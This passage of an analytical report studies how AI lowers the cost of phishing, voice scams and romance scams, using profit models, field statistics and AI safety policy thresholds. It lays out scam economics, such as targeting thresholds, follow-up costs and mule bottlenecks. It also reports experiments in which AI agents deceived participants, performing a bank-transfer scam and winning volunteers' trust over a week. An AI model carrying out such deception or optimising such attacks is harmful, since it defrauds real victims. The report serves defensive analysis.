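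| Smallest amount worth pursuing | $2,000 | $15 |
| People worth attacking | 5,000 | 667,000 |
| Expected victims | 10 | 1,333 |
| Expected takings | $170,000 | $268,000 |
| Cost of messages | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit from attacking only these people | $150,000 | $248,000 |
| Profit from attacking the whole list | −$3.7 million | $246,000 |

The number of victims rises by a factor of 133, but the total amount stolen rises by only 57%, because the additional victims have little to lose. The estimated increase in harm is therefore much larger when measured in victims than in dollars.

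The last two rows concern visibility. At $4 per message, the attacker has to know who has more than $2,000, because writing to everyone would lose a lot of money. At three cents, writing to everyone earns almost as much as writing only to the right people. Cheap tailoring thus removes both of Herley's conditions, that the target be unusually valuable and that the attacker know which people are.

The example assumes that the cheap message works as well as the expensive one. In the university experiment, 24% of recipients clicked on the expert's messages and 10% on the software's. With those click rates, the threshold for manual attacks falls to about $830, and the threshold for the software is still about 55 times lower.

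### Tailored attacks on ordinary people

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* extends this reasoning to language models. It predicts that they will make tailored attacks possible on a mass scale, and that ordinary people will face attacks that were once worth the effort only against a bank or an executive. This prediction does not depend on the models being reliable or better than skilled criminals. If 10% of attempts fail because the model has made something up, the attacker loses only 10% of the proceeds.

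One of the paper's scenarios is close to spear phishing. Malware that has infected a computer often sends itself to the owner's contacts, usually with a crude message. A language model could read the owner's past conversations, pick the contacts who seem most likely to be fooled, and imitate the owner's style. The researchers did not test this because they saw no ethical way to do it realistically. We can roughly estimate the costs from the study of hijacked work accounts, in which the median attacker gained one account for every 542 colleagues targeted. Even if tailoring did not improve that success rate, tailoring every message by hand would cost about $2,170 per account gained, compared with $16 using AI.

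The researchers tested whether AI could search stolen data for something to exploit. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of about 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and it correctly identified one who was having an affair with a coworker. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, so a blackmailer would have needed to collect that much from this one secret to break even. Searching the collection for passwords cost less, at $60 to $100, but conventional software found about half as many for $1.50.

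In early 2025, some of these attacks were possible but not yet worth the money. The paper predicted that falling prices would change that, and noted that GPT-4o-mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 was at launch, and better at finding passwords. The cost of tailored emails, which need only a few web pages per person, had already fallen to cents.

### When extra replies lose money

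A first message that takes little effort to send can still lead to a lot of work. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, examined emails that promise the recipient a share of a fortune. On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Since many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would name almost any other country.

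Herley's explanation is that an absurd story discourages replies from people who would later become suspicious. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange by email and sometimes by phone. If the person becomes suspicious halfway through, the scammer has spent hours on them for no return.

A made-up example shows how this can be profitable. A plausible email brings 1,000 replies, and 10 of those people eventually pay $2,000 each. An absurd email brings only 100 replies, but 8 of those people pay.

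| Cost of follow-up per reply | Profit, plausible email | Profit, absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $14,000 |
| 40 cents | $19,600 | $15,960 |

When follow-up is expensive, the less believable email is far more profitable, even though it gets a tenth of the replies. If follow-up cost only 40 cents, the more believable email would be the better choice. Scammers who automated their conversations should therefore start writing more believable emails.

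Herley's argument fits the wording of the emails, but Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that his paper gives no success rates, and that the Nigerian emails may simply come from beginners who copy an old formula and rarely succeed.

The cost of follow-up also changes who is worth attacking. If each click or reply costs the attacker F in further work, the profit per message becomes p(mq − F) − wt − C. When F is larger than mq, every reply loses money, and the attacker would lose money even if the messages were free. For the hypothetical list of a million people:

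| Follow-up cost per click | Threshold at $4 per message | Threshold at 3 cents | Increase in people worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $15 | 133-fold |
| $5 | $2,250 | $265 | 8.5-fold |
| $50 | $4,500 | $2,515 | 1.8-fold |

Ten minutes of work at $30 an hour costs $5, which is enough to eliminate most of the increase in targets that cheap emails would otherwise bring.

Cheaper follow-up also has a limited effect, because scammers already pursue their best prospects. Herley considers a case where the attacker can guess fairly well who will pay, and a payer brings in nine times what it costs to pursue someone who won't. If 1% of people would pay, the most profitable strategy is to pursue only 1.6% of everybody, which finds 34% of the payers. If pursuing someone cost an eleventh as much, with the other assumptions unchanged, the best strategy would find 82% of the payers,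 or 2.4 times as many.

Low costs also help attackers survive a run of failures. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. In Herley's example each attempt costs $20, so that run would cost $20,000, and the attacker can't tell whether to persist or give up. At three cents an attempt, the same run would cost $30. Cheap attempts also give the attacker more victims to learn from, and Herley considered the shortage of known victims the main obstacle to predicting who will pay.

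### Moving the money

Thieves who steal bank passwords also need money mules, and Herley, drawing on earlier work with Florêncio, identified the supply of mules as the bottleneck. A gang with 20 mules, each of whom can handle two transfers, can empty 40 accounts. If better or cheaper phishing raises the gang's supply of passwords from 100 to 1,000, it can still empty only 40 accounts.

The low price of stolen passwords fits this explanation. According to anecdotal reports that Herley cites, criminals sell them for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account. Buyers would presumably pay much more if getting the money out were easy.

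But a shortage of mules is a bottleneck mainly when a thief takes money from an account and the bank can take it back. It matters less when victims send the money themselves in a form nobody can reverse, and it does not seem to be what limits cryptocurrency scams. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* mentions that Bitcoin changed the economics of malware by making illicit transfers easier. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

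### Running out of people

Herley pointed out that software that finds dozens of victims in one day may not find dozens more the next. It will have used up the easiest targets, and sending the rest another message may not help much. Suppose that 100 people on a list of 1,000 would ever fall for a certain kind of lure, and that each of them has a 50% chance of clicking on any one email. The first mailing catches 50 people, the second 25 more and the third about 12 more. Ten mailings catch almost all 100, twice as many as the first. If instead all 1,000 people had the same 5% chance each time, ten mailings would catch about 400. An experiment that sent one email would find a 5% click rate on either list, so it cannot show how many people an attacker would catch by sending more.

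In the abstract of a talk, Herley notes that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for each. If every attacker can tailor emails cheaply, people will get more tailored emails from more senders, and may get used to them as they did to mass phishing.

Email providers track how senders have behaved and block or set aside messages from those with a bad record, so an attacker may need to buy a new web address after every few messages. In the 2024 profit model, this cost one cent per email. Adding 10 cents would raise the cost of an email tailored by hand from $4 to $4.10, and that of a cheaply tailored one from three cents to 13. On the hypothetical list, 77% of the people worth attacking at three cents would no longer be worth attacking, compared with 2% of those worth attacking by hand. Small added costs could therefore be an effective defence against cheaply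 tailored phishing.

Filters have a similar effect. If they stopped 99% of tailored emails, as Cisco estimated they did for mass phishing, each delivered email would cost $3 instead of three cents. Mass mailings are easy to recognise partly because the copies are alike, whereas tailored emails differ from one another. The university's filter, for example, missed almost all the emails the researchers tested it on.

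### Can AI do the follow-up work?

All of these calculations assume that humans do the follow-up. Experiments since 2024 have tested whether AI can hold the conversation, and in one case whether it can transfer the money.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that makes voice phishing ("vishing") calls using GPT-4 Turbo and commercial speech software. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant took three calls without knowing that the caller was a machine. One of the calls was an attempt to get an invented secret: the chief executive's phone number, or the secretary's password or social security number.

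Overall, 52% of participants gave the secret away. The rate was 77% among those whose instructions contained no warning and 33% among those who had heard that the company had already been a victim of such calls. The researchers estimated that a successful call cost $0.50 without the warning and still only $1.16 with it, which implies just under 40 cents per call, successful or not.

Real calls would probably succeed less often. The participants were protecting an imaginary company, had nothing of their own to lose, and had agreed to answer the phone. Figueiredo and colleagues also excluded 20 people whose answering machines took the calls, while a real attacker would have to pay for calls that don't reach a potential victim. The experiment had no human caller for comparison, so it measures the cost of automated calls but not how much AI helps the attacker.

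Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an AI agent could complete a scam when the victim is gullible. Their agent, based on GPT-4o, used a web browser to carry out the theft while talking to a researcher who played the victim. They ran five scams five times each, checking the results on real websites, and the agent succeeded in 36% of the runs. In one of its five attempts at a bank transfer, it logged in, asked the "victim" for the security code and moved the money, which took 26 actions and about three minutes.

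Fang and colleagues report an average cost of under $0.75 per successful scam, but this counts only the runs that worked. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, including them raises the average to about $1.80 per success, and to $12.55 for the bank transfer, which worked only once. Many failures came from misheard passwords and usernames, which better speech recognition would reduce. The agent did not have to persuade anyone, and a bank could still reverse the transfer. The agent did the work of the person at the keyboard, but a scammer would still need a mule to receive the stolen money and pass it on.

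The best comparison with human callers is a more recent study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 4,100 US adults each judged a single recording or transcript of a call. Across the five scams, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The highest rate, 36%, was for a cloned voice of a sister in distress. Some of the AI voices did about as well as human ones. As in the email survey from Brigham Young University, these are stated intentions, and counting "unsure" as compliance raises the rates.

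According to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a human caller would lose $27 an hour at US wages, while the three best AI voices would earn between $1 and $3. The human and AI callers were about equally persuasive, so almost all of the difference is labour cost. But Heiding has commented that a caller in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects that to change in the coming years. This is consistent with the figures. If the US wage was the $34.55 used in the earlier email study, a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour, which leaves $5.50 after a $2 wage.

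Profit per hour understates the advantage of automation, however, because a person can make only one call at a time. By the summary's estimate, the most profitable voice would need 226 days of continuous calling to pay back $16,120 in development costs. With 100 calls running at once, it would take a little over two days. But at three minutes per call, that is 48,000 calls a day, and the attacker could soon have trouble finding enough people who answer.

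### A week with a stranger

Romance scams need far more follow-up than a phone call. In the kind that Gressel and colleagues studied, criminals spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust, then steer them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gangs traffic many of the workers and hold them in guarded compounds. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors of this trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and built trust with them, almost entirely through scripted text conversations.

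In a test of whether AI could do that work, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, believing both to be human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%, an efficacy uplift of 2.5. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more.

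With 22 people, those percentages mean 10 installations for the AI and 4 for the human. Because the same people judged both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many obeyed both, which the paper does not report. Chance would produce a gap like this about 3% of the time if everyone who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and 18% of the time if nobody obeyed both. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and volunteers may have found one more useful.

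The human partners were not professional scammers, which probably favoured the AI. Volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment could not measure how many would have lost interest in the first hour. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. The result is decent evidence that a 2025 model could sustain a friendly conversation for a week without being found out, but weak evidence that it did this better than an experienced criminal would.

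Gressel and colleagues do not give a cost per success, but they report insiders' view that the gangs had not automated more mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models. Falling AI prices may since have changed that. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages, and a few described pilots in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once. Content filters are unlikely to stop these conversations because they look friendly. Three commercial filters failed to correctly flag any of 250 simulated ones.

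The gangs still gave the last stage to senior staff, who persuade the victim to invest and deal with any resistance. If AI did all the work of the other 87% of staff, and staff numbers reflect the hours needed, a gang that retrained everyone for the last stage could handle up to 7.7 times as many victims. If a gang kept only its present senior staff, and they were already fully busy, it would save on labour but could not handle more victims.

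### How many more victims?

The number of victims depends on whichever resource runs out first. The table is for an attacker who works 160 hours a month, gets clicks from 10% of recipients and makes money from 2% of clicks. AI cuts the attacker's working time per message from ten minutes to one.

| What limits the attacker | Victims a month, 10 minutes per message | Victims a month, 1 minute per message | Increase |
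|---|---|---|---|
| Only the time spent on messages | 1.9 | 19 | 10-fold |
| Also half an hour of follow-up per click | 1.5 | 4.8 | 3.25-fold |
| No follow-up, but only 2,000 new targets a month | 1.9 | 4 | 2.1-fold |
| No follow-up, but a way to move money from only one victim a month | 1 | 1 | None |

Cheaper lures produce proportionally more victims only in the first row, where the attacker has plenty of new targets, messages keep arriving and succeeding at the same rate, and the steps after the click are quick. The increase can be even larger if tailoring used to be unprofitable, because the number of victims starts from zero.

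Automating the follow-up would make the second row the same as the first. It would help little in the third, where the attacker has run out of people to target, and not at all in the fourth unless AI also provided a way to move the money. In the fourth row, the attacker might do best to spend the saved time looking for richer victims.

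## What real attacks show about volume and yield

Nobody outside a criminal group can watch its attacks from start to finish. Email companies count the messages they catch, police count victims' complaints, and blockchain analysts count payments. Total losses depend on the number of attempts, the success rate and the money taken per success, but field data usually covers only one of these, or the product of two.

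Data up to mid-2026 shows that attackers use AI widely, mostly to save time. Scam operations that buy AI tools receive far more payments than those that don't, though they may already have been larger before buying them. There is almost no field evidence on whether the average attempt has become more likely to succeed.

### Half of spam, but how much spam?

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda analysed unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that they trained software to recognise AI text using emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which they assumed people had written. Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025) reports that AI was writing about 51% of spam by the end of the period.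 For business email compromise, the researchers estimated about 14%.

These shares don't show whether attackers sent more emails. Suppose spammers sent 100 emails a day before ChatGPT. If AI now writes 51 of those in place of people, the total is still 100. If people still write 100 and AI adds 104, the total is 204. AI's share is about 51% in both cases. For business email compromise, the possible increase is much smaller. With a 14% share, there would be only 16% more messages even if every AI-written message was extra.

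The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda detected. If AI-written emails get past its filters more often than others, their true share is higher.

The AI share is low in business email compromise, even though AI should save the most labour where attackers tailor each message. Columbia's Asaf Cidon, quoted in Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers*, explained that these attacks need more careful tuning to the victim's situation. Attackers also have good reason to avoid a clumsy email when each attack has so much money at stake. But the AI share was still rising in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

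Some uses of AI could raise success per attempt. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that attackers used AI to reduce typos and bad grammar, and that they ran A/B tests, which compare several versions of an email to see which works best. Varied wording may also help emails reach the inbox. If a filter that used to block 99% of a mailing blocks only 98%, twice as many emails arrive, even though the attacker sends the same number and the text is no more persuasive. A collection of intercepted emails can't show whether success per attempt rose, because it has no record of who would have clicked.

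Individual tailoring was still rare in a sample of real phishing emails from APWG, even though AI has made it much cheaper. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had AI models grade 6,000 of the emails. The models classified 3,937 as spear phishing, but these scored only 8.6% for personalization, compared with 75% to 92% for emails that AI had written from Instagram posts. The real figure could be higher, because people are unlikely to report an email they believe. AI may also have helped write some of the real emails from 2023 onwards, so this is not a clean comparison of human and AI writing.

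### More volume, lower returns

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what attackers tell each other. They collected 97,895 threads with AI-related keywords from cybercrime forums, all started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added data up to July 2026.

Researchers found that AI had caused no major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. Beginners got little from AI that ready-made scripts did not already give them, while skilled hackers used it to save time on ordinary programming. AI mattered more for writing phishing emails and other first messages to victims, running social media bots, and some romance scams. Criminals had already automated much of this work.

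Many of the schemes that adopted AI earn very little per attempt and stop working when too many people copy them. When their income fell, members who earned advertising money from low-quality websites used AI to produce more pages. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had become warier of automated messages, and some thought that contact with a real person was now worth more. Others speculated that as fraud grew, fewer new victims were left.

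Volume can therefore rise while success per attempt falls. If AI lets a scammer contact ten times as many people, and the extra competition halves the success rate, the scammer still gets five times as many victims. Someone who looked only at success per attempt would conclude that AI had made scams less of a problem.

From January 2026, many forum members began using Claude for programming. People often complained that they had finished a project with AI's help but could not make money from it, so writing the software had not been their bottleneck.

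The study draws on forums that are open to anyone, so it provides little direct evidence about corporate fraud or gangs that work in private. Forum members who find a profitable method also have a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that useful methods on these forums normally lead to a trade in tools and tutorials, and they found no such trade for using AI to automate running a criminal business.

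Companies that track attackers also describe AI mainly as a way to save time. In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) lists about two dozen ways attackers use AI, from translation to ransomware negotiations, and says most of them automate time-intensive work. Anthropic has reported that espionage groups used its coding tools. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary of that report, the groups automated common open-source tools to work at greater scale and did not invent new techniques.

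Verizon (2026) found that the median attacker had researched or used AI for 15 attack techniques. According to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*, the AI section of Verizon's annual breach report draws on a study of 793 attackers, conducted with Anthropic. The number of techniques measures how broadly these attackers use AI, but not how many attacks they carried out or how many worked. If Anthropic identified the attackers through their use of its models, the study also cannot measure what share of all attackers use AI.

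### What the FBI's complaints can show

*FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, from PYMNTS, reports that the FBI's totals for all internet crime rose in 2025. The last row of the table gives the average loss per complaint.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| Reported losses | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| Loss per complaint | $19,300 | $20,700 | +7% |

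Most of the growth in losses came from a rise in the number of complaints, which could mean more attacks, a higher success rate, or victims who are more willing to report. The rise did not come from complaints about phishing and spoofing, which stayed almost level, although the FBI counts some losses from phishing under other crimes.

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. It counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with $893 million in losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). These made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $39,900, almost twice the $20,300 for all other complaints.

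That gap does not show that AI doubles the yield of a scam. Investment scams tend to be expensive for victims, and they made up 71% of the AI-related losses ($632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*), compared with 41% of losses among all complaints ($8.6 billion, according to the FBI). The AI group would therefore have a high average loss even if AI made no difference within any type of crime.

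The count also depends on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. People may recognise a faked video of a celebrity after losing their money, but few could tell that a chatbot wrote an ordinary email. The FBI warns that its AI figures could be too low.

### Nine times as many payments

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has published the most direct field comparison of scams with and without AI. According to Investment Executive, it looked for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency and compared their takings with those of other scammers. The totals come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* and the daily figures from ForkLog. The last row was calculated for this report.

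| | With a visible link to AI sellers | Without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Takings per transfer | $138 | $133 | 1.04 |

The AI-linked operations took in more money a day because they received about nine times as many transfers. Each transfer was worth about the same as in other operations.

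That still does not separate volume from efficacy, because only successful attempts produce transfers. These operations could have contacted nine times as many people with the same success rate, the same number of people with nine times the success rate, or three times as many people with three times the success rate. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* concludes that the operations were "reaching more people and converting more of them". Blockchain data can't support this conclusion because it doesn't include the people who refused to pay.

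The calculation in the last row is also rough, because Binance describes the daily takings as a median, while the takings per operation are an average. At $518 a day, an ordinary operation would need almost four years to collect $719,000, which suggests that a few very large operations pull up the average. The typical AI-linked operation may get payments of ordinary size, but the largest ones, which take most of the money, may not.

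The bigger problem is that the operations that bought AI tools may already have been larger, since a gang with many victims has more use for automation and more money to spend on it. The comparison group may also use AI. A scammer who pays for AI tools by card or uses a free chatbot leaves no record on the blockchain, and workers in the romance-scam gangs described earlier used ChatGPT every day. Data on the same operations before and after they bought the tools would be much stronger evidence, especially if it included the number of people they contacted.

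Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams took $17 billion in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, according to Fortune (2026). The average loss per payment rose from $782 to $2,764 (253%). If the total and the average cover the same payments, the number of payments fell by almost two-thirds.

So the money per success, m, rose, while the number of successes fell. Chainalysis links the larger losses to better targeting and partly to AI. But scammers could also have moved to richer victims without AI, and Chainalysis's comparison gives no sign that the typical AI-linked operation gets larger payments.

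### Success rates without the failures

To calculate a success rate, researchers must count failed attempts as well as successful ones, but most industry surveys start from breaches, which are attacks that worked.

IBM's 2026 study covered 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. More than one in four reported AI-generated attacks, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. This figure counts each organisation once, however many such attacks it noticed.

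The average cost of a breach does not follow a clear pattern either. It fell to £3.13 million in the UK but rose by 18% in Germany and 22% in South Africa, although attackers could use AI against targets in all three countries. These figures measure costs to victims, which can be high even when the attacker earns nothing.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that the success of mobile social engineering is "up 40%", which seems to measure success per attempt. The wording suggests growth over a year, but the figure may be the gap between phone and email attacks, because Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* describes fraudulent texts and calls as more successful than email phishing. In either case, the figure doesn't compare attacks that used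 AI with attacks that didn't.

Verizon also found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, a share that had grown by more than half in a year. That leaves a smaller share for all other causes, so phishing's share could fall even while the number of successful phishing attacks rises.

Even a real rise in success rates might have nothing to do with AI. From November 2024, Microsoft saw a surge in ClickFix, a trick in which a fake pop-up or support message persuades people to run a harmful command on their own computers. Attackers first got in this way in 47% of the attacks that Microsoft's Defender Experts service reported over the year, compared with 35% for phishing. The trick works with or without AI, but someone who simply compared success rates before and after attackers began using AI could credit AI with its success.

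### How 26 volunteers became an industry statistic

Industry reports lack field data on success per attempt, so they have cited the 2024 experiment, in which 14 of 26 volunteers clicked on fully automated AI emails. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*, published in October 2025, calls an increase in the scale and efficiency of attacks the most significant change in phishing over the last year. Microsoft screens about five billion emails a day, but the report's page on phishing trends doesn't include a count of phishing emails or click rates from Microsoft's customers. As evidence, it cites the experiment's finding that AI-automated emails "achieved 54% click-through rates compared to 12% for standard attempts".

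That sentence has no reference. Two sentences later, Microsoft writes that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, with a note citing the 2024 preprint. Since the report covers Microsoft's fiscal year 2025 "unless otherwise stated", readers could easily mistake the 54% for Microsoft's own data. They also wouldn't learn that emails written by human experts got the same click rate.

Later versions of the claim moved further from the experiment. A Microsoft summary document lists the 54% under the heading "Speed", although it is a click rate. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (November 2025) stated that AI-enhanced phishing campaigns "now achieve" 54%, which presents a result from one group of volunteers as the current performance of real criminals.

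The press then repeated the numbers. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* took them from The Register, which had taken them from Microsoft. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compares AI's emails with "human ones" in its headline and says that most of the report's data comes from Microsoft's fiscal year. The email security company Paubox made the strongest claim. Its *Microsoft: AI makes phishing 4.5x more effective and far more profitable* says the report "measured" a click rate of 54% for AI emails and 12% for manually written ones, but the 12% was for one generic email adapted from spam.

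The two figures also have different baselines. The 4.5-fold increase in clicks is relative to that generic email, while the fiftyfold increase in profit is almost certainly relative to the expert's email and due to speed, although Paubox partly credits higher engagement. Multiplying the two figures to get a 225-fold increase would be a mistake because the profit estimate already includes the click rates.

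The 54% click rate is also a poor guide to other groups. It is more than five times the rate for the AI-tailored emails in the university field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, and about 19 times the rate among Hoxhunt's trained users in March 2025.

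## How AI developers count saved time and cost in their safety tests

AI developers have to judge a model before they release it, so they cannot wait for field data. Several have published safety policies with thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company promises to add safeguards or stop development. Some thresholds depend on what a model can do, and others on how much time or money it saves an attacker. In phishing, AI has reduced the time attackers spend far more than it has raised click rates, so whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded.

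### A price index for attacks

The most detailed argument for counting cost comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, separate "capability uplift" from "throughput uplift". Capability uplift improves attackers' skills, so that more people can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift increases the speed and scale of attacks. (New risks from autonomous AI systems form a third category.)

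Throughput uplift is close to volume uplift, but capability uplift overlaps only partly with efficacy uplift. A novice who can build a phishing page only with a chatbot's help has gained a capability, even if the page fools nobody. If an expert who could already run phishing attacks gets a few more clicks with AI, that is a gain in efficacy but not a new capability.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a collapse in the time, money and expertise that attacks require. Few people have had enough of these to carry out complex attacks. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take experts months. If AI does part of that work, more people could carry out such attacks. The researchers propose tracking this change the way economists track inflation. Evaluators would take a "basket" of typical attacks and estimate again what each requires as AI improves. The researchers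 studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack for the basket, including phishing.

Making a stage of an attack cheaper matters little if it was already cheap, so the researchers also looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that took at least 10% of the total cost. Ten of Google's security experts estimated what it would cost a colleague of average skill to repeat thirteen famous attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, without AI. Preparing the means of attack took 36% of the cost on average, researching the target 19% and delivery 8%.

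These shares limit what AI can save. If AI made all three stages free, the average attack would still cost 37% as much as before, a 2.7-fold reduction. A tenfold reduction would require AI to remove 90% of the cost, including most of the work after the attacker gets in.

For ordinary phishing, the researchers list three bottlenecks: researching the target, creating the malicious link or attachment, and delivering it. They expect AI to help by automating that research and by writing more convincing emails and websites. The list omits the later conversations and money transfers that limit many scams.

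For each bottleneck, they suggest measuring four things:

- how long the AI takes, compared with a person or a non-AI tool
- how often it succeeds
- how much skill the user still needs
- how easily it can repeat the task on other targets

A "cost differential score" would then summarise the results, but the paper gives no formula for it and no score for any model. A formula would have to specify how to score a system that does better on one measure and worse on another. In the university field experiment, for example, the software was much faster than the expert but got fewer than half as many clicks per email.

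### Fifty hacking challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. They concluded in 2025 that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and did not yet give them breakthrough capabilities.

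The low solve rate supports only the second half of that conclusion, because it measures how often the model succeeded, not how much time it would have saved a person. The evidence for speed and scale has to come mainly from the records of how attackers used AI.

None of the reported results measures phishing. The researchers include phishing in a chart of potential cost reductions, but the tests behind the chart measured hacking skills. The closest category was information gathering, in which the model solved 11% of the challenges. In the 2024 email experiment, its researchers judged 88% of the AI tool's profiles of people accurate and sufficient. The models and tasks were different, so one test is not a reliable predictor of the other, since a model that is bad at probing a computer network can still be good at looking up a professor.

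The 2025 conclusion is now out of date for hacking. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. For phishing emails, the evidence that AI saves time remains much stronger than the evidence that it achieves a higher success rate than experts.

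### From time saved to severe harm

Under OpenAI's first draft policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model posed a "medium" cyber risk if it made attackers much more productive at key tasks, "e.g. >2x time saved". OpenAI listed hacking tasks, but its explanation also mentioned low-level groups that use phishing.

The draft had a separate category for persuasion. A model reached "medium" if it was about as persuasive as typical human writing. OpenAI thought such a model would significantly help scammers and spear phishers, and compared the effect to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". The company could still release a model rated "medium".

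OpenAI dropped both thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). It said that the "low" and "medium" levels played no part in its practical work and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. "High", the lower of the two remaining cyber levels, covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI is still concerned about the volume of attacks, but the threshold sets no figure for time or cost.

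The top level, "Critical", depends only on a model's abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI repeated that definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the level. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI was still using the "High" and "Critical" ratings in November. In October, it wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity".

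Google DeepMind adopted a cost threshold and later dropped it. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defined its cyber thresholds by ability, such as fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, and treated lower cost only as a reason that ability mattered. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) made cost part of the thresholds. One was a drastic reduction in the cost of attacking poorly protected organisations. The other was help with high-impact attacks that produced "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold).

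Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dropped the tenfold figure after seven months, in version 3.0 (September 2025). Under that version, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps that wording. A model could in principle reach this threshold by making attacks either more numerous or more effective.

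According to the online commentary *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, the catastrophic outcomes in Meta's 2025 policy included widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams". "Long form" suggests drawn-out deceptions such as romance scams more than single emails. The test in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* was whether AI would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Meta announced a replacement policy in April 2026, and the test in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* is whether AI would "substantially contribute".

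That change matters for attacks that AI makes cheaper. Criminals already run romance scams with human workers, so AI does not uniquely enable these scams. Replacing most of those workers with software could still be a substantial contribution.

| Policy | What the cyber threshold depends on | Could cheaper phishing reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 ("medium") | Time saved, for example more than twofold | Probably |
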